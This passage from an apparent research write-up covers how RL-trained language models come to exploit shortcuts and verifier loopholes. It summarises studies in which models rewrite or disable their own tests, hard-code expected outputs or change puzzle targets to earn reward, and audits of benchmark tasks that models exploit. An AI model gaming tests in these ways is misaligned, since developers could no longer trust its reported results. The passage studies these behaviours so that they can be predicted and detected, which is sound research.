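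The same shortcut rule works on many instances of a generated task, but the answers differ. For example, the greedy coin rule gives two coins for one target and three for another. Practice on one target helps with others only if the network calculates their answers in a similar way. That seems likely for a policy that writes out the greedy steps, but less certain for one that answers immediately.

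### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the timing

Propensity can be a poor predictor of when exploitation becomes common, even for a single known loophole. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 training set-ups. One loophole let the model write the function that tested its own program. Another let it hard-code the outputs of example tests shown in the prompt. The paper defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

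Deng and colleagues found that a policy that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't always reach onset sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between runs with the same settings. More responses per prompt could make onset earlier, presumably because a rare exploit had more chances to appear. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it earlier. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until later, when fewer correct responses compete with the exploit.

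These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within the same run, where all patterns share a learning rate and problem order. A developer can therefore use exposure to rank the rules in one planned run, but exposure is much less useful for deciding whether a different training set-up will be safe for 500 steps.

To predict timing, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model answers correctly, exploits the loophole or does something else. It learns from a few real runs how rewards on one problem change these probabilities on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and simulated eight new set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each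 set-up to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

The simulator saves money on large runs, but it requires small training runs first, so it can't serve as a check before any training. It also needs a way to detect exploitation in each response. Answers reached through a shortcut would be marked correct in the small runs unless the developer added conflict instances.

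In the hard-coding environment, clear hard-coding was initially much rarer than ordinary bugs among the programs that passed only the example tests, but it still took over. An ordinary bug usually helps on one problem, while hard-coding can work on all of them. A developer should therefore measure exposure separately for each method, because a total for all accepted errors could consist mostly of mistakes that will never spread.

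### Where propensity comes from

The fine-tuning that often precedes reinforcement learning can change a model's propensity to use shortcuts a lot. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can earn reward by changing the target or making the test always pass.

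Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training, but Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, so a small share of cheating examples isn't always enough to make a model learn to cheat.

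In the three small models tested with a fixed set of 2,000 examples, cheating began latest when 5% of the examples contained cheating, and earlier at 10% and 20%. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing every cheating example before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout later training, and the true success rate reached about 78%.

The examples may also influence which exploit a policy uses most. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. This difference is consistent with an effect of exposure, although the two models also differed in size.

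Public fine-tuning data can contain a higher share of bad solutions than this. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 program fixes from data used to train an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, but a language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% to be wrong. The wrong fixes Rajan describes differ considerably, so they aren't equivalent to a single exploit making up 6.9% of the data.

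Shortcuts are harder to remove from such data than cheating solutions. Khalifa and colleagues could find the cheating solutions by checking whether each one reached the target, but a worked solution that uses a shortcut would pass this check. For the coin task, a developer would have to look for solutions that take the largest coin each time without comparing alternatives. The developer should also measure propensity on the fine-tuned model, just before reinforcement learning starts, because measurements on the original model may be badly out of date.

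### Do models do better on flagged tasks?

Another way to check a flag is to see whether other models succeed unusually often on the flagged tasks. Rajan tried this with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where models fix real software bugs and tests check their fixes. He had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. He then flagged the 28 tasks where at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix.

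Across 134 public submissions, models passed flagged tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than unflagged tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. This looks like good evidence that the audit found tasks that models exploit.

But Sonnet 5.5 had passed only 32 of the 49 tasks in any way, and all 28 flagged tasks were among them. Flagging all 32 would have given a gap of 27.1 points. When Rajan compared the flagged tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, the difference was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.09$). Combining three attacker runs gave stronger evidence ($p = 0.014$), but he calls the effect modest. Most of the original gap existed because if one model can pass a task, other models usually can too.

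The same thing can happen with baseline solvers, because a greedy rule and a model that reasons properly are both likely to do better on small mazes than large ones. So the developer has to compare mazes of similar difficulty.

The number of tasks flagged also depended on which model attacked them. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, exploited 22.4% of the tasks, while Sonnet 5.5 exploited an average of 57.8%. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a task is safe. Rajan doesn't say whether training on flagged tasks damages a model.

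### Applying exposure to shortcuts

A shortcut competes with correct reasoning for the same reward, so what matters is whether it succeeds more often than the policy's other responses.

The average-advantage formula can take this into account if $a$ is the rule's accuracy and $q$ is the policy's overall pass rate. For the two rules in the opening example, the total advantage per step is:

| Rule | Uses per step | Rewards per step | Total advantage, pass rate 20% | Total advantage, pass rate 60% |
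|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.26 | 0.23 | +0.45 | +0.16 |
| Right 40% of the time | 12.8 | 5.1 | +6.4 | −5.2 |

The 40% rule earns about five rewards per step whether the policy starts with a pass rate of 20% or 60%, so its exposure is the same. Training strongly reinforces the rule at 20% but suppresses it at 60%, because the policy's other responses then do better than the rule. A check based on exposure alone would give a false alarm at 60%.

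The pass rate also changes during training. A weak policy might adopt the 40% rule, then drop it once its reasoning succeeds more than 40% of the time. The 90% rule would keep a positive advantage for much longer, if the policy produces it at all. This resembles the later takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed, where a rarer pattern with a higher acceptance rate replaced the first.

An average over all prompts can still miss a dangerous shortcut. Suppose half of the instances are small and half are large, and the policy reasons correctly 90% of the time on small instances and 10% of the time on large ones. A shortcut that always works on large instances and never on small ones is right half the time, the same as reasoning, so its average advantage is zero. But in a large group of responses, its advantage is about +3 on a large instance and about −3 on a small one. A policy that can tell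 the two sizes apart will learn to use the shortcut only on large instances. The developer should therefore calculate the score separately for each difficulty level.

### Measuring a shortcut's propensity

A lone "{" is easy to count, but an answer from a shortcut usually looks like any other correct answer. One way to estimate how often the starting policy uses the shortcut is to sample it on the conflict set and count how often it gives the shortcut's wrong answer. This assumes that the policy uses the shortcut about as often on conflicts as on other instances.

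Detecting a rare behaviour requires a large sample. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs. A rule with a propensity of 0.1% would appear about four times in that sample. If a behaviour never appears, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so at 256 responses per step it would be rewarded at most 0.19 times per step on average.

This approach works poorly for tasks with yes-or-no answers. A policy that guesses will agree with any yes-or-no rule about half the time. In SimpleLogic, where problems with many rules usually have the answer "true", a guesser would match the rule-count shortcut on about half of the problems without counting rules. Many other useless rules would match just as often, so the developer can't use these rates to predict which rule the policy will learn.

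In such a task, training can gradually make "true" more likely when the prompt has many rules, without the policy having to find a new kind of response. Which shortcut it learns then probably depends on which clues the network can pick up most easily.

### Features that networks prefer

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of preference in classifiers trained on labelled examples. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). A baseline solver that uses one feature mainly measures that feature's predictivity.

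They generated data in which two hidden numbers each gave a clue to the label. The first clue was right 90% of the time. The second was less reliable, but they made it more available by enlarging its signal in the input. When this signal was large enough, networks relied more on the second clue than on the first.

Some reliance on the weaker clue is sensible, because it still carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the data:

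$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Networks with more layers had a larger bias. Networks that could only combine their inputs linearly had relatively little bias, and adding one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

The researchers found the same effect in images that each contained a square and a larger circle. The colour of each shape helped predict the label. An image classifier relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

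For generated puzzles, this suggests that a model could learn an easily read clue, such as a grid size in the first line, instead of a more reliable clue that requires comparing distant parts of the prompt. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments used neither reinforcement learning nor language models. The features that are easy to learn may also differ between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch.

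A shortcut's availability is also hard to measure separately from its correlation with the correct label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), one measure of availability rose as that correlation grew stronger. When a dataset had several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than another. Exposure has a similar limitation, since it is better at predicting the first loophole a policy exploits than at predicting later ones.

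### What a training log cannot reveal

Watching the training run is not a reliable substitute for these predictions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the prompts, responses and verifier's decisions aren't enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose two versions of a task use the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one version and some are wrong in the other. The policy gets the same rewards in both, so training produces the same records, and a monitor that uses only those records can't tell the versions apart.

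The proof assumes no other knowledge of the right answers. In practice, a developer can check a sample of accepted answers, and Moya and colleagues show how such checks can help correct the training. Answers from a shortcut would pass these checks, so the developer still needs to test the policy on conflict instances, both before and during training.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested these predictions directly on shortcuts, which would mean running baseline solvers on generated tasks, training a policy on the same tasks and checking which of the solvers' rules the policy learned. A less well-known study may exist.

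Such an experiment might not need artificial seeding, because taking the largest coin first is a natural way to start a coin problem, while almost no policy would answer a maths problem with a lone brace. The researchers could record each rule's accuracy, propensity and expected advantage before training, and afterwards test the policy on a conflict set for each rule. They would need to include some rules that are accurate but rarely used and others that are common but less accurate. If the most accurate rule were also the one the policy used most often, every measure would predict the same shortcut, and the experiment couldn't show which measure to trust.
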